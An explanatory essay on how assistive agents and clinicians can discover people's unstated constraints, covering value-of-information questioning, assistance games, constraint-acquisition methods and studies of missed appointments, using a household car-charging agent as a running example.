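Medical Xpress' *Ridesharing may not reduce number of missed medical appointments, study finds* (2018) reports that offering patients rides also did not appear to reduce missed appointments in ordinary medical care. The article explains why patients may lack transport even when their insurance pays for it. Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, covers travel to non-emergency appointments, but patients have to book it in advance, often by several days, and can wait a long time for the car. An agent that found this benefit in a patient's insurance record would be wrong to conclude that the patient could get to the clinic tomorrow.

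### Reminders and bus passes for court dates

Missing a court date can lead to an arrest warrant, so defendants have a strong reason to attend, but many still miss hearings. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023) reports a randomized trial of text reminders among 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. The reminders reduced the share of clients jailed for missed court dates from 6.2% to 4.8%.

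Defendants often mention transport as an obstacle to attending court, according to *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failures to Appear in Criminal Court?*, J-PAL's summary of a trial in Seattle. In that trial, Brough, Freedman and colleagues (*Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, 2022) gave public transport cards to defendants leaving jail on randomly chosen days. Some cards held $15, and others gave two to three months of free travel. Among defendants with the longer pass, 49% missed their first pretrial hearing, the same share as in the comparison group.

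This is weaker evidence against a transport problem than the vaccination study provides. The pandemic stopped the trial at 468 of a planned 4,000 defendants, and the results for the longer pass are compatible with a fall of as much as 15 percentage points in missed hearings. The $15 cards were also a poor test, because half of them were empty within 22 days and the hearing came, on average, 27 days after the defendant received the card. Brough and colleagues could still conclude that the passes were less cost-effective than text messages. Even on the most optimistic reading, preventing one missed hearing with the longer pass would cost at least $500.

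The Seattle trial tested transport alone, but people often face more than one obstacle. Suppose 100 people miss a hearing. Fifty only forgot the date, 20 forgot it and also had no way to get there, 4 remembered but had no transport, and 26 had other reasons. Bus passes alone would bring 4 of them to court, reminders alone would bring 50, and both together would bring 74. In a trial of passes alone, transport would seem hardly to matter, although 24 of the 100 lacked it. The vaccination study's result is more convincing because the study added the ride to a reminder.

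The same reasoning applies to what people tell an agent. A defendant who says they missed a hearing because of the bus fare may be telling the truth and still miss the next one, even with a free bus pass, because it also conflicts with a work shift.

### How health apps decide when a user is available

Some health apps are designed to account for simple constraints on their users. HeartSteps, a research app that encourages people to walk, sends a suggestion only when the user is *available*. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2016) describe the rule in *Sample size calculations for micro-randomized trials in mHealth*. The app treats users as unavailable if the phone's sensors suggest that they are driving or already walking, if the phone has no connection, or if they have turned the suggestions off.

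The design of the trials depends on this rule. In a micro-randomized trial, the app decides at random, many times for each person, whether to send a prompt, but only at moments when the person is available. The effect of a prompt at time t is

$$\beta_t = E\left[\,Y_{t+1}(1) - Y_{t+1}(0) \mid I_t = 1\,\right]$$

Y is the outcome shortly afterwards, such as the number of steps, with a prompt (1) and without one (0). I is 1 when the user is available, and E is the average over users. The formula measures the effect of prompts only when the user is available, so a good result doesn't justify sending them at other times.

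*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports a six-week trial of the HeartSteps app with 44 adults. The app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up sitting, or nothing, up to five times a day at times the users had chosen. Walking suggestions added 59 steps on average over the next 30 minutes, a rise of 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. Walking suggestions added 271 steps at the start of the study, but the effect shrank as the weeks went on. Users may have grown bored with the messages or learned which ones they could not act on, and step counts alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

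Availability in this sense means that a prompt is safe and can reach the user, but the user may still be unable to walk. A phone's motion sensors can clearly detect driving, but not a fever or a sleeping child whom the user cannot leave. At those moments the phone lies still on a table, just as it does when the user is idle and would benefit from a walk. Users can use the off switch in such cases without giving a reason, but they have to remember it, and someone who has just fallen ill may well forget.

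The gap matters most for people who must limit exertion. In myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), activity beyond a person's limit can make symptoms much worse, often hours or days later. In its 2021 guideline on the illness, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians not to offer programmes that raise activity by fixed steps, and recommends that people plan their activity to stay within their limits.

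HeartSteps did not test prompts for people with ME/CFS, and its outcome measure would suit them badly. If a user with ME/CFS followed a walking suggestion on Monday afternoon and spent Wednesday in bed, the suggestion would still count as a success, because the measure covers only steps taken in the 30 minutes after it. An app that learned from that measure could learn to send the same suggestion again as soon as the user was out of bed.

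## When to ask and when to act

An exercise app could ask whether its user is well enough to walk today, and the household agent could ask whether anyone needs the car before morning. Either question might prevent a serious mistake, but an agent that asks before every action saves its users little effort. Each evening, the household agent has to choose between moving the car's charging to midnight, leaving the schedule unchanged, and asking first.

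### A reward that only the user knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard model for such choices, the *assistance game*. A user and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for whatever makes an outcome good or bad for the user. Only the user observes θ. The agent starts with a prior over θ and can do well only by learning more about it. The agent should learn what the user wants without coming to want it for itself. For example, an agent that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person.

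In this game, users sometimes do better by teaching the agent than by pursuing their goal directly. In one of the paper's examples, the user makes two office items, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the user and a paperclip 0.49. Acting alone, the user would make two staples. An agent with no earlier evidence would respond by making 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. The household's charging log contains no such hints, because the residents were not trying to teach anything when they plugged in the car.

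The game is an imperfect model of hidden constraints. Both players can see the state of the world, so a designer has to put the 11 p.m. departure into θ, as a heavy penalty for an empty battery. The game also assumes that the user knows θ completely, but nobody in the household knew when the uniform had to be dry. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the original game's assumption that the user also knows the agent's prior. Real users rarely know what an agent takes for granted, though a night worker who knew that the agent put the chance of a night shift at 2% would probably mention the shift.

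Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two players can act optimally based only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. A question's value to the agent therefore depends on how the answer would change that belief.

### What a question is worth

Let b be the agent's belief, b(θ) the probability it gives to θ, and U(θ, a) the benefit of action a when θ is true. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

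$$V(b) = \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

Suppose it first asks question q. Each possible answer y would change its belief to b_y, and it would then pick the best action under that new belief. The *value of information* of the question is the expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, to agents built on language models. The agent takes the value of each candidate question and subtracts a penalty for asking. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks that question; otherwise, it acts.

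If the agent's probabilities are accurate, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can be useful because it grants permission. If Muse had asked Matt Robb whether a buyer could come that night, a yes would have confirmed that he was home and authorised the visit.

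### The car at 6 p.m.

Suppose moving the charge to midnight gains 2 if the household can wait and loses 30 if it is constrained because the car leaves at 11. Leaving the charge alone gives 0. Asking the residents loses 0.5 in time and attention, and they answer truthfully. If p is the probability that the household is constrained, the options compare as follows.

| Option | If free | If constrained | Expected value |
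|---|---|---|---|
| Move the charge | 2 | −30 | 2 − 32p |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decide | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 − 2p |

An agent that could not ask would move the charge whenever p was below 6.25%. Asking is better than moving the charge when 1.5 − 2p is greater than 2 − 32p, which is when p is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. Asking is better than leaving the charge alone when 1.5 − 2p is greater than zero, which is when p is below 75%. Asking is therefore the best option when p is between about 1.7% and 75%.

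More generally, if a question costs c, a right move gains G and a wrong one loses L, asking is best when

$$\frac{c}{L} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{G}$$

The possible loss sets the lower limit of the range in which asking is worthwhile, and the possible gain sets the upper limit. As the penalty for asking rises, the range narrows from both ends. At a penalty of 1.5, it runs from 5% to 25%, and above 1.875 it disappears.

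Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Users could rate how good or bad each outcome would be, or set the two thresholds directly.

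Asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%, is a common shortcut that doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. At a 5% chance of a constraint, an agent using that rule would move the charge without asking, for an expected gain of 0.4, while asking first would give 1.4. Dong and colleagues compared their method with confidence thresholds in a guessing game where naming an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly earned 10. When each question reduced the score by 0.01, their method scored 14.14 and the best threshold they found scored 11.49.

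### When the user can correct the agent

Asking is less useful when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the residents get a message with the new charging time and can cancel it with one tap, reducing the harm from a wrong move from 30 to 1. Moving the charge is then worth 2 − 3p, where p is the chance of a constraint. Moving it without asking is best until p reaches 50%, asking is best from there to 75%, and above that the agent should leave the charging time unchanged. Asking helps most at around 67%, where it is only 0.17 better than the alternatives.

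Acting first works only if someone sees the message by about 9:30, the latest the car can start charging. If there is a 10% chance that nobody cancels a wrong move by then, the average harm from a wrong move rises from 1 to 3.9. Acting first is then best only if the chance that the move is wrong is below about 13%.

The calculation also treats each night separately, although one answer can stay valid for weeks. If the household is free to wait on each of the next 30 nights, the question still costs 0.5, but moving the charge saves 60 in total. Asking is then better than never moving the charge unless the chance of a constraint is above 99%. An agent that is 95% sure the household is constrained should therefore still ask once, but not every night.

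### How REVOIR decides

The car example has only two possibilities, and the numbers are given. With most requests, an agent has to come up with the possibilities itself. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, a method that uses a language model to do this, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They did not test it on car charging, but the example is a convenient way to follow the steps.

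The model first writes several plain-language hypotheses about what the user wants. It scores how well each one fits the conversation and turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Suppose the car stays home all night in four hypotheses, which have a combined weight of 90%, and leaves at 11 in the fifth, which has the other 10%.

Next, the model proposes questions and simulates the user's answers under every hypothesis. For "Does anyone need the car before morning?", the answer is no under the first four hypotheses and yes under the fifth. After each simulated answer, the agent updates its weights, chooses an action and scores the result. It charges the car at midnight if the answer is no, which scores 2, and leaves the charge alone if the answer is yes, which scores 0. The weighted average is 1.8, or 1.3 after subtracting 0.5 for asking.

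REVOIR then compares two value functions:

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = E\left[V^{\text{act}}(b_y)\right] - C_{\text{ask}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + P_{\text{cor}} \left( E\left[R(b_{\text{cor}})\right] - C_{\text{cor}} \right)$$

R(b) is the expected reward of the action the agent would take under belief b, minus the penalty for that action. The C terms are the penalties for having the user read a question, answer it and make a correction. P_cor is the probability that the user corrects the agent, and b_cor is the belief after a correction. REVOIR estimates P_cor as 1 minus the largest weight, so the estimate falls as the belief concentrates on one hypothesis. If the action is final, there is no correction term, and the difference between the two functions is the value of information minus the penalty for asking.

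The agent asks only if asking is worth more than acting immediately. With a 10% chance of a constraint and no corrections, acting immediately is worth 0, because the best immediate choice is to leave the charge alone. Asking is worth 1.3, so the agent asks, then repeats the procedure after the answer. REVOIR values each question as if the agent would act right after the answer, so it can fail to ask two questions that are useful only together.

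### How well it works

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent cooks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users who were among the examples. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than a policy that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

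The ADAPT score counts every preference equally, even when one is a constraint, such as non-dairy milk for a user with a milk allergy. If that user also wants drinks served first, an agent that serves the drinks first but uses cow's milk scores 50%. A higher average score therefore doesn't show that REVOIR avoids the most harmful mistakes.

The second test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. With a small open model and the largest allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the simulated user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same accuracy. The other methods needed more questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible. REVOIR thus moved towards acting first, which was the better choice in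 the car example. But the test penalized only long messages, and a wrong first answer did no lasting harm comparable to the loss of 30 from missing a shift.

Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. GPT-5.4-mini asked for less clarification as its reasoning effort rose, and its accuracy improved unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed the actors from every version of the film. For this model, answering directly scored higher than the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. An agent can give several answers to a question about a film, but it usually has to pick one time to charge a car.

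Newer models can be much better at asking questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer service tasks with simulated users who gave details only when asked. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per task and gained 31.9 points. REVOIR might therefore add less to the strongest models than it did to the smaller ones in its tests.

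### Less uncertainty, same plan

Many agents choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Suppose the household agent already knows that the car leaves at 11 every night, and thinks the driver is equally likely to work at a hospital or a warehouse. Asking where the driver works would remove one bit of uncertainty, the most that any yes-or-no question can. But the car needs the same charge either way, so the answer would not help the agent make this decision, and asking would still carry the penalty of 0.5.

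Suppose the agent does not know about the departure and puts its probability at 10%. Asking whether anyone needs the car before morning removes only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because the answer is probably no. Yet it raises the expected result from 0 to 1.8, before subtracting the inconvenience of asking. An agent choosing between the two questions by information gain would ask about the employer instead.

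Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that used information gain in this way. On the film-style questions with final answers, this version asked up to nine questions per conversation and never quite matched the original, which reached its best accuracy with fewer than six. The difference in accuracy was small, so the original's main benefit was that it asked fewer questions.

Zhang and colleagues report a failure that may have the same cause. They adapted Dong and colleagues' method into a filter for deciding when to ask, but it did not reduce the burden on users, and it lowered task scores by two points compared with allowing unlimited questions. The filter checked whether a question's estimated information gain about the user's needs met a threshold, so it could approve questions that would not change the agent's action. The result is therefore weak evidence against the value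 of information itself, though it shows that a practical version can fail when it measures the wrong thing.

### Guessed numbers

One objection is that the agent has to guess every number in the calculation. REVOIR's weights come from a language model's own scores. The loss may be even harder to estimate, since an agent that doesn't know about a night shift cannot know how much harm missing it would cause.

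Rough guesses are often good enough, however, because asking about the car is best across a wide range of probabilities. The agent would ask at both the 20% prior used earlier for a constrained household and the 42% it reached after three evenings. Even if the penalty for a wrong move were 10 instead of 30, asking would be best from 5% to 75%.

Overestimating the risk of a constraint does much less harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true chance of a constraint is 1% and the agent thinks it is 10%. It asks an unnecessary question and loses 0.2 compared with acting. If the true chance is 10% and the agent thinks it is 1%, it moves the charge and loses an average of 2.5 compared with asking.

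The agent's choices can also stay nearly as good when it predicts users' replies badly. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, simulated users brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's predictions did not include such replies, but its accuracy still matched or beat that of the other methods. Users could also set the limits themselves, as in LookOut. A resident may find it easier to say "always ask about the car, never about the towels" than to put a number on how bad a missed shift would be.

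### What an interruption costs

Another objection is that 0.5 may be far too low for the burden a question puts on the user. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people to answer emails in a simulated office while a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes. Excluding the interruptions themselves, people finished faster when interrupted, in about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, and made no more errors. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Questions related to the work were no less disruptive than unrelated ones. An agent that measures the burden of a question only by lost time would therefore miss the added stress and effort.

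A household agent would interrupt far less often than a coding agent, but even one question can be disruptive at a bad moment. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions to bug fixing, and 30 to 60 minutes when the interruptions came during architecture and security work. It also cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a coding agent that took account of what the programmer was doing, compared with 47% for one that was constantly present.

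An agent can often make a question less disruptive by choosing when to ask it. A good time to ask is 6 p.m., when a resident is standing beside the car with the charging cable and the agent does not need to decide yet. Asking at 2 p.m. might wake the night worker. Horvitz found that people wanted more time before accepting help with a longer email, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user did not respond, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared.

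Users also seem to mind pointless questions more than long ones. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the less useful questions more tiring 74% of the time. Question length predicted their judgements little better than chance. The annotators read transcripts rather than being interrupted themselves, so the study is weaker evidence about annoyance in daily life.

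A simple way to interrupt users less is to limit the number of questions an agent can ask. In the customer service tests, limits of one to three questions cut the estimated burden on users by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task score. But agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, and the limits kept only 49–80% of the improvement that came from asking. Under such a limit, an agent might not ask the question that would have kept it from stranding a night worker.

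In a shopping test, each simulated customer had about seven requirements they had not mentioned. Even with no limit on questions, the agents uncovered only 31% of these requirements. Asking too much was therefore not the main problem in this test, and stricter limits on questions would not have solved it.

### The constraint nobody listed

The most serious objection is that the agent may never consider the relevant constraint. Suppose the car stays home overnight in all five of REVOIR's hypotheses. The agent then calculates a zero chance of a constraint, and every simulated answer to "Does anyone need the car before morning?" is no. Asking appears to lose 0.5 and gain nothing, so the agent moves the charge and strands the night worker. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

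REVOIR can add hypotheses as a conversation continues. If the worker cancels the midnight charge and explains why, the model can then include the possibility of a night departure. That helps the following night, but only after the agent has made a mistake or the worker has happened to override it in time. A designer could instead reserve some probability for constraints missing from the model. A reserve of 2% would be just enough to make the agent ask about the car, where a wrong move has a penalty of 30. The agent would not ask about towels if the penalty for a wrong move were only 1, so it would be cautious mainly where mistakes have large penalties.

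The size of the reserve is also a guess, and the agent still needs a question that can reveal a constraint it has not considered. Suppose a general question such as "Is midnight all right?" reveals a hidden constraint only half the time, because the resident who answers forgets about the other's shift. If the agent moves the charge whenever it hears no objection, asking is best only when the probability of a hidden constraint is between about 3.3% and 8.8%, instead of between 1.7% and 75%. A reserve of 2% would then be too small to make the agent ask.

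## Which questions find a constraint

An agent can ask whether anyone needs the car before morning only if it first suspects that someone might. It can often learn enough to choose a good question without interrupting anyone.

### What to check first

The agent can avoid asking the user a question by reading the hospital's roster, but reading everything it can open would expose a lot of private information to find one departure time.

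*AURA* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested a more selective approach in a simulated town. Anyone can see where the characters are, but an agent has to look up whether they are busy or what mood they are in. A user who asks where Lin Wei is may want to know if she is free to talk. AURA uses a language model to estimate how far a literal answer would fall short of what the user needs, and this estimate sets a limit of zero to five look-ups. In this example the limit is three, but the agent stops after two because it has found that she is busy.

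On 50 factual questions, an agent that made all eight possible look-ups each time scored 0.77 for accuracy, while AURA scored 0.70 with an average of 1.4 look-ups. On 30 questions that touched on private information, AURA made no forbidden look-ups, while a method that planned its look-ups from the literal question broke the access rules 79% of the time and was about as accurate. For an agent with access to two people's messages, a small loss of accuracy seems acceptable if it prevents forbidden look-ups. AURA gave no benefit when its tools could not reach the missing fact, which is always the case with an unobserved constraint.

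Records can also mislead an agent. For *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled in one week. After a calendar tool suggested times, they noted what they would change and what information the calendar lacked. The calendars omitted planned absences and colleagues' real working hours, and didn't distinguish meetings from time people had blocked out to work alone. An empty slot at 11 p.m. is therefore weak evidence that the night worker is at home.

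### Three ways to ask

An open question, such as "What should I know before I move the charging?", can reveal a constraint the agent has never considered. But the resident has to work out which facts matter, and people often leave out even obvious ones. In the diaries, 57% of the first requests for a meeting did not mention its length, and 28% gave no time frame.

A resident can answer a yes-or-no question about one change, such as "May I start the car at 9 p.m.?", in a second and without giving a reason, so this kind of question suits private constraints. But a "no" to 9 p.m. doesn't show whether 8:30 would work, and the resident may be able to accept either of two changes but not both.

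The agent can also propose a concrete plan: "On Thursday the car starts at 9 p.m. and the laundry finishes at 3 a.m. Does that work?" The residents can compare this with what they have to do on Thursday, much as Boston's parents did with the published school timetable. If they reject the plan, the agent learns that something is wrong, but not which part to change.

### Asking until one plan is safe

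*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a method for choosing yes-or-no questions. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. It could cross a carpet and make it dirty, or move a box and open a door. The robot sorts the features its actions might change into three groups: free features, such as its own position, which it knows it may change; locked features, which it knows it may not change; and unknown features.

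The robot may not change an unknown feature without permission. It could obey this rule by standing still, so a second rule requires it to reach the goal. It asks about one unknown feature at a time until it has a plan that changes only free features, or until the answers prove that there is no such plan. If none exists, it tells the user that it cannot do the job safely.

Their main example, which is easy to adapt to the household, has two plans that share one unknown feature. Suppose the electricity supplier offers $5 if the residents use almost no power between 6 and 9 p.m. on Thursday. Both of the agent's plans delay charging the car until 9 p.m. One plan runs the laundry at 2 p.m., when the noise might wake the night worker, and the other runs it after midnight, when the uniform might not dry in time. The agent estimates a 0.5 chance that the car can wait and a 0.6 chance, for each laundry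 time, that it is acceptable.

An obvious heuristic is to take the plan most likely to be safe and ask first about the part most likely to be allowed. Here that means asking about the laundry. If the residents accept the first laundry time, the agent still has to ask about the car, which makes two questions. If they refuse it, the agent asks about the other time. A second refusal ends the search after two questions, while a yes means asking about the car as well. The average is

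$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (2 + 0.6) = 2.24$$

It is better to ask about the car first. If the car can't wait, neither plan works and the agent can stop after one question. If it can, the agent asks about one laundry time, and about the other only if the residents refuse the first:

$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7$$

Finding the exact best order takes too long when many features are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues score each question by its expected progress towards proving either that a plan is safe or that no plan is. To prove that a plan is safe, the agent needs permission for the car and for one of the laundry times. To prove that no plan is safe, it needs one or more refusals that together rule out every plan. A yes about the car meets one of the two requirements for safety, and a no rules out both plans, so the question scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2, or 0.75. A question about either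 laundry time scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.5.

This score can lead to a poor choice of question when a safe plan is unlikely. If the car had a 90% chance of being free and each laundry time only 10%, the agent would still ask about the car first and would need 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the laundry would take 2.09, because the user would probably refuse both times, which would show that no safe plan exists. A second score also includes an estimate of the chance that any safe plan exists, and with it the agent would ask about the laundry first. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets that the robot might not be allowed to cross, using either score took close to the minimum number of questions. With 14 carpets, finding the exact minimum took about 41 seconds of computing per question.

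The method counts questions but does not account for how much harm a wrong change would do. An agent using it would ask about towels as readily as about the car, and would ask even if it were 99% sure of the answer.

The method also assumes that the answers are independent. If the residents say that the car can't wait because of a shift, the agent should become less confident that it can wash the uniform overnight, but this method would leave that probability at 60%. It can't represent conditional permissions either, such as allowing the late laundry only on nights off.

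On most evenings the agent already has a safe plan, which is to leave the schedule unchanged, and a question is useful only if it leads to a better one. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) addresses this case for a robot that may ask its user one question about a few features. The robot first discards any feature that its best plan would leave unchanged whatever the user said. It then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case *regret*, where regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question of the same size. This method requires no probabilities, which helps an agent that has no estimate of how common night shifts are, but it also means that a very unlikely case can determine which question the agent asks.

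### Narrowing down a rejected plan

In *interactive constraint acquisition*, the agent has a list of candidate constraints and proposes a complete plan that breaks at least one of them. If the user accepts the plan, the agent deletes every candidate that the plan broke. If the user rejects it, at least one of those candidates must be real, and the agent asks about smaller parts of the plan to find out which. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) explains how QuAcq, a well-known method of this kind, narrows down the candidates after a rejection.

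In a household version of their example, eight jobs each take an hour. Running the water heater and the dishwasher together blows the fuse, but the agent knows only that any two jobs might clash. It proposes running the water heater, dishwasher and dehumidifier at 9 p.m. and each of the other five jobs in its own hour. When the residents say no, the agent asks four more questions, using QuAcq.

| Part of the plan | Answer |
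|---|---|
| The three 9 p.m. jobs and one other | No |
| Water heater and dishwasher at 9 p.m. | No |
| Water heater alone at 9 p.m. | Yes |
| Dishwasher alone at 9 p.m. | Yes |

The two jobs are acceptable separately but not together, so the agent has found the clash. QuAcq removes about half of the remaining jobs at each step, so the number of follow-up questions grows slowly as plans get longer. Later versions skip questions whose answers the agent can already work out. If only pairs of jobs can clash, the agent can predict three of the four answers in the table and needs to ask only about the water heater and dishwasher together.

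Finding every constraint this way still takes the user a lot of work. Tsouros and Stergiou tested the methods on a timetable for 24 university exams, where no two exams could share a slot and exams from the same semester had to fall on different days. QuAcq needed 3,856 questions, and their improved method needed 1,222. They acknowledge that people could hardly answer that many questions without mistakes. However, the methods started this test with no known constraints, and a university would normally supply the basic rules first.

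Newer methods learn, as they ask questions, which candidate constraints are likely to be real. After several pairs of exams have turned out to clash, for instance, the agent can expect similar pairs to clash too. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) used a simple version that counted how often each type of constraint had proved real, and the paper's methods cut the number of questions by up to 60%. *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and Guns, 2023) used machine learning instead and cut the number by up to 72%. Its method did not help on a randomly generated problem, which had no pattern to learn. Even if a 72% cut applied to the 1,222 exam questions, 342 would remain, and answering them at ten seconds each would take nearly an hour.

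The numbers are high partly because these methods are designed to learn every constraint. A university that builds a timetable each term may find this worthwhile, but a household agent that needs one workable plan for Thursday can stop at the first plan the residents accept.

A wrong answer can also permanently remove a real constraint from the agent's list of candidates. Suppose the residents accept a timetable with the laundry after midnight because neither remembers the uniform. The agent then deletes the uniform's deadline and cannot recover it by asking more questions. These methods treat every answer as correct, and Tsouros and colleagues leave wrong answers to future work. Until someone solves that problem, an agent should treat "yes" as permission for this Thursday only, because the household may still have a constraint that nobody remembered.

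### Turning talk into constraints

People rarely answer in the yes-or-no form that these methods need. One employee in the meeting diaries wrote, "I need to meet before I pick my child up." Lawless and colleagues used the diaries to design MeetMate, a scheduling system that accepts objections in ordinary language. A language model turns each objection into a short program that checks whether a given time satisfies it. A separate solver then picks the time t with the highest score:

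$$t^* = \arg\max_{t} \sum_i w_i f_i(t)$$

Here f_i(t) is 1 if time t satisfies request i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the weight of that request. This split works well because the language model can interpret varied phrasing and the solver can reliably check every time t.

MeetMate also checks whether it has the information to apply a request. If a user wants to meet before leaving on vacation, the system can ask for the departure date. In tests on requests from the diaries, GPT-4 wrote programs that ran 97% of the time, and 96% of the meeting times they accepted satisfied the request. But it correctly judged whether it had the information to apply a request only about 80% of the time. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks. Misjudging whether the information is available is the more worrying error, because a user may believe the agent is respecting a constraint that it has no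 data to check.

MeetMate infers the importance of a request from its wording. In one example, a request containing "need" goes to the top of the list, while the same request with "if possible" goes to fourth place. This could penalise polite people. A parent who has to take a child to school might write "after ten if possible", and MeetMate would treat a constraint as a mild preference. The agent could avoid this by asking whether a time before ten would be impossible or just inconvenient.

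The formula also returns a time even when every time breaks the most important request. MeetMate adds a sentence about which requests each suggestion satisfies and which it breaks, which helps if the user reads it. For a real constraint, it would be safer to follow Zhang and colleagues and report that no time works.

Lawless and colleagues then watched ten people use MeetMate and found that they formed their preferences as they reacted to its suggestions. Contrasting options helped. In the diaries, one employee had complained about suggestions that were "back to back on the same day", so MeetMate can spread several suggestions across different times. Contrasting options also help an agent find constraints, because if a resident rejects midnight, 12:30 and 1 a.m., the agent learns little more than it would from one refusal.

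### How doctors miss hints

Patients often hint at a constraint without stating it. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) measured how often doctors follow up on such hints. Researchers sent actors posing as patients to 111 doctors in the United States, who did not know which patients were actors. The actors performed versions of four scenarios, each of which included one hint of a possible medical complication and one of a difficulty in the patient's life, such as a lack of money or transport. Depending on the version, one hint, both or neither pointed to a real problem that the treatment plan had to take into account.

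*Physicians ignore patients' red flags* (Medical Economics, 2010) reports that the doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about life circumstances. They wrote error-free plans in 73% of the visits without a complication, 38% of those with a medical complication, 22% of those with a complication from the patient's life, and 9% of those with both. Doctors asked about life circumstances in roughly half the visits but got far fewer of those plans right, so some probably asked and still didn't adapt the treatment. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports that doctors who overlooked such hints were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

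Actors follow a script, so a later study used real patients. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues asked patients at two Veterans Affairs clinics to carry hidden recorders into appointments with 139 trainee doctors, who had agreed to be recorded but did not know which visits were being recorded. The researchers searched the medical records and recordings for warning signs, such as missed appointments or blood pressure that had risen without an obvious cause. They found 548 warning signs in 403 visits, and the doctors asked about 32% of them.

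Doctors asked about only 17% of the records of missed appointments, which clinics also use to decide whom to double-book. The study confirmed 208 underlying difficulties, but doctors asked 177 times, so patients must have volunteered at least 31. When a difficulty came up, doctors adapted the plan in only 59% of cases. An agent could fail in the same way if it records that the car leaves at 11 but schedules the charge for midnight because its planner never reads the note.

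The problem improved within nine months in 71% of the cases where the doctor adapted the plan and 46% of those where the doctor did not. The doctors were not randomly assigned to adapt their plans, so part of the gap may reflect easier problems or better doctors. The people who judged the outcomes did not know what the doctor had done, so biased scoring is unlikely.

For each warning sign, the researchers wrote a model question to compare with what the doctor said. In one example, the doctor mentions that the patient's diabetes used to be under control but no longer is, then asks, "What do you think is going on in your life" that might explain the change. A patient might answer that moving to the night shift has made it harder to take medication on time. By mentioning the change, the doctor lets the patient know which part of life is relevant without suggesting a cause.

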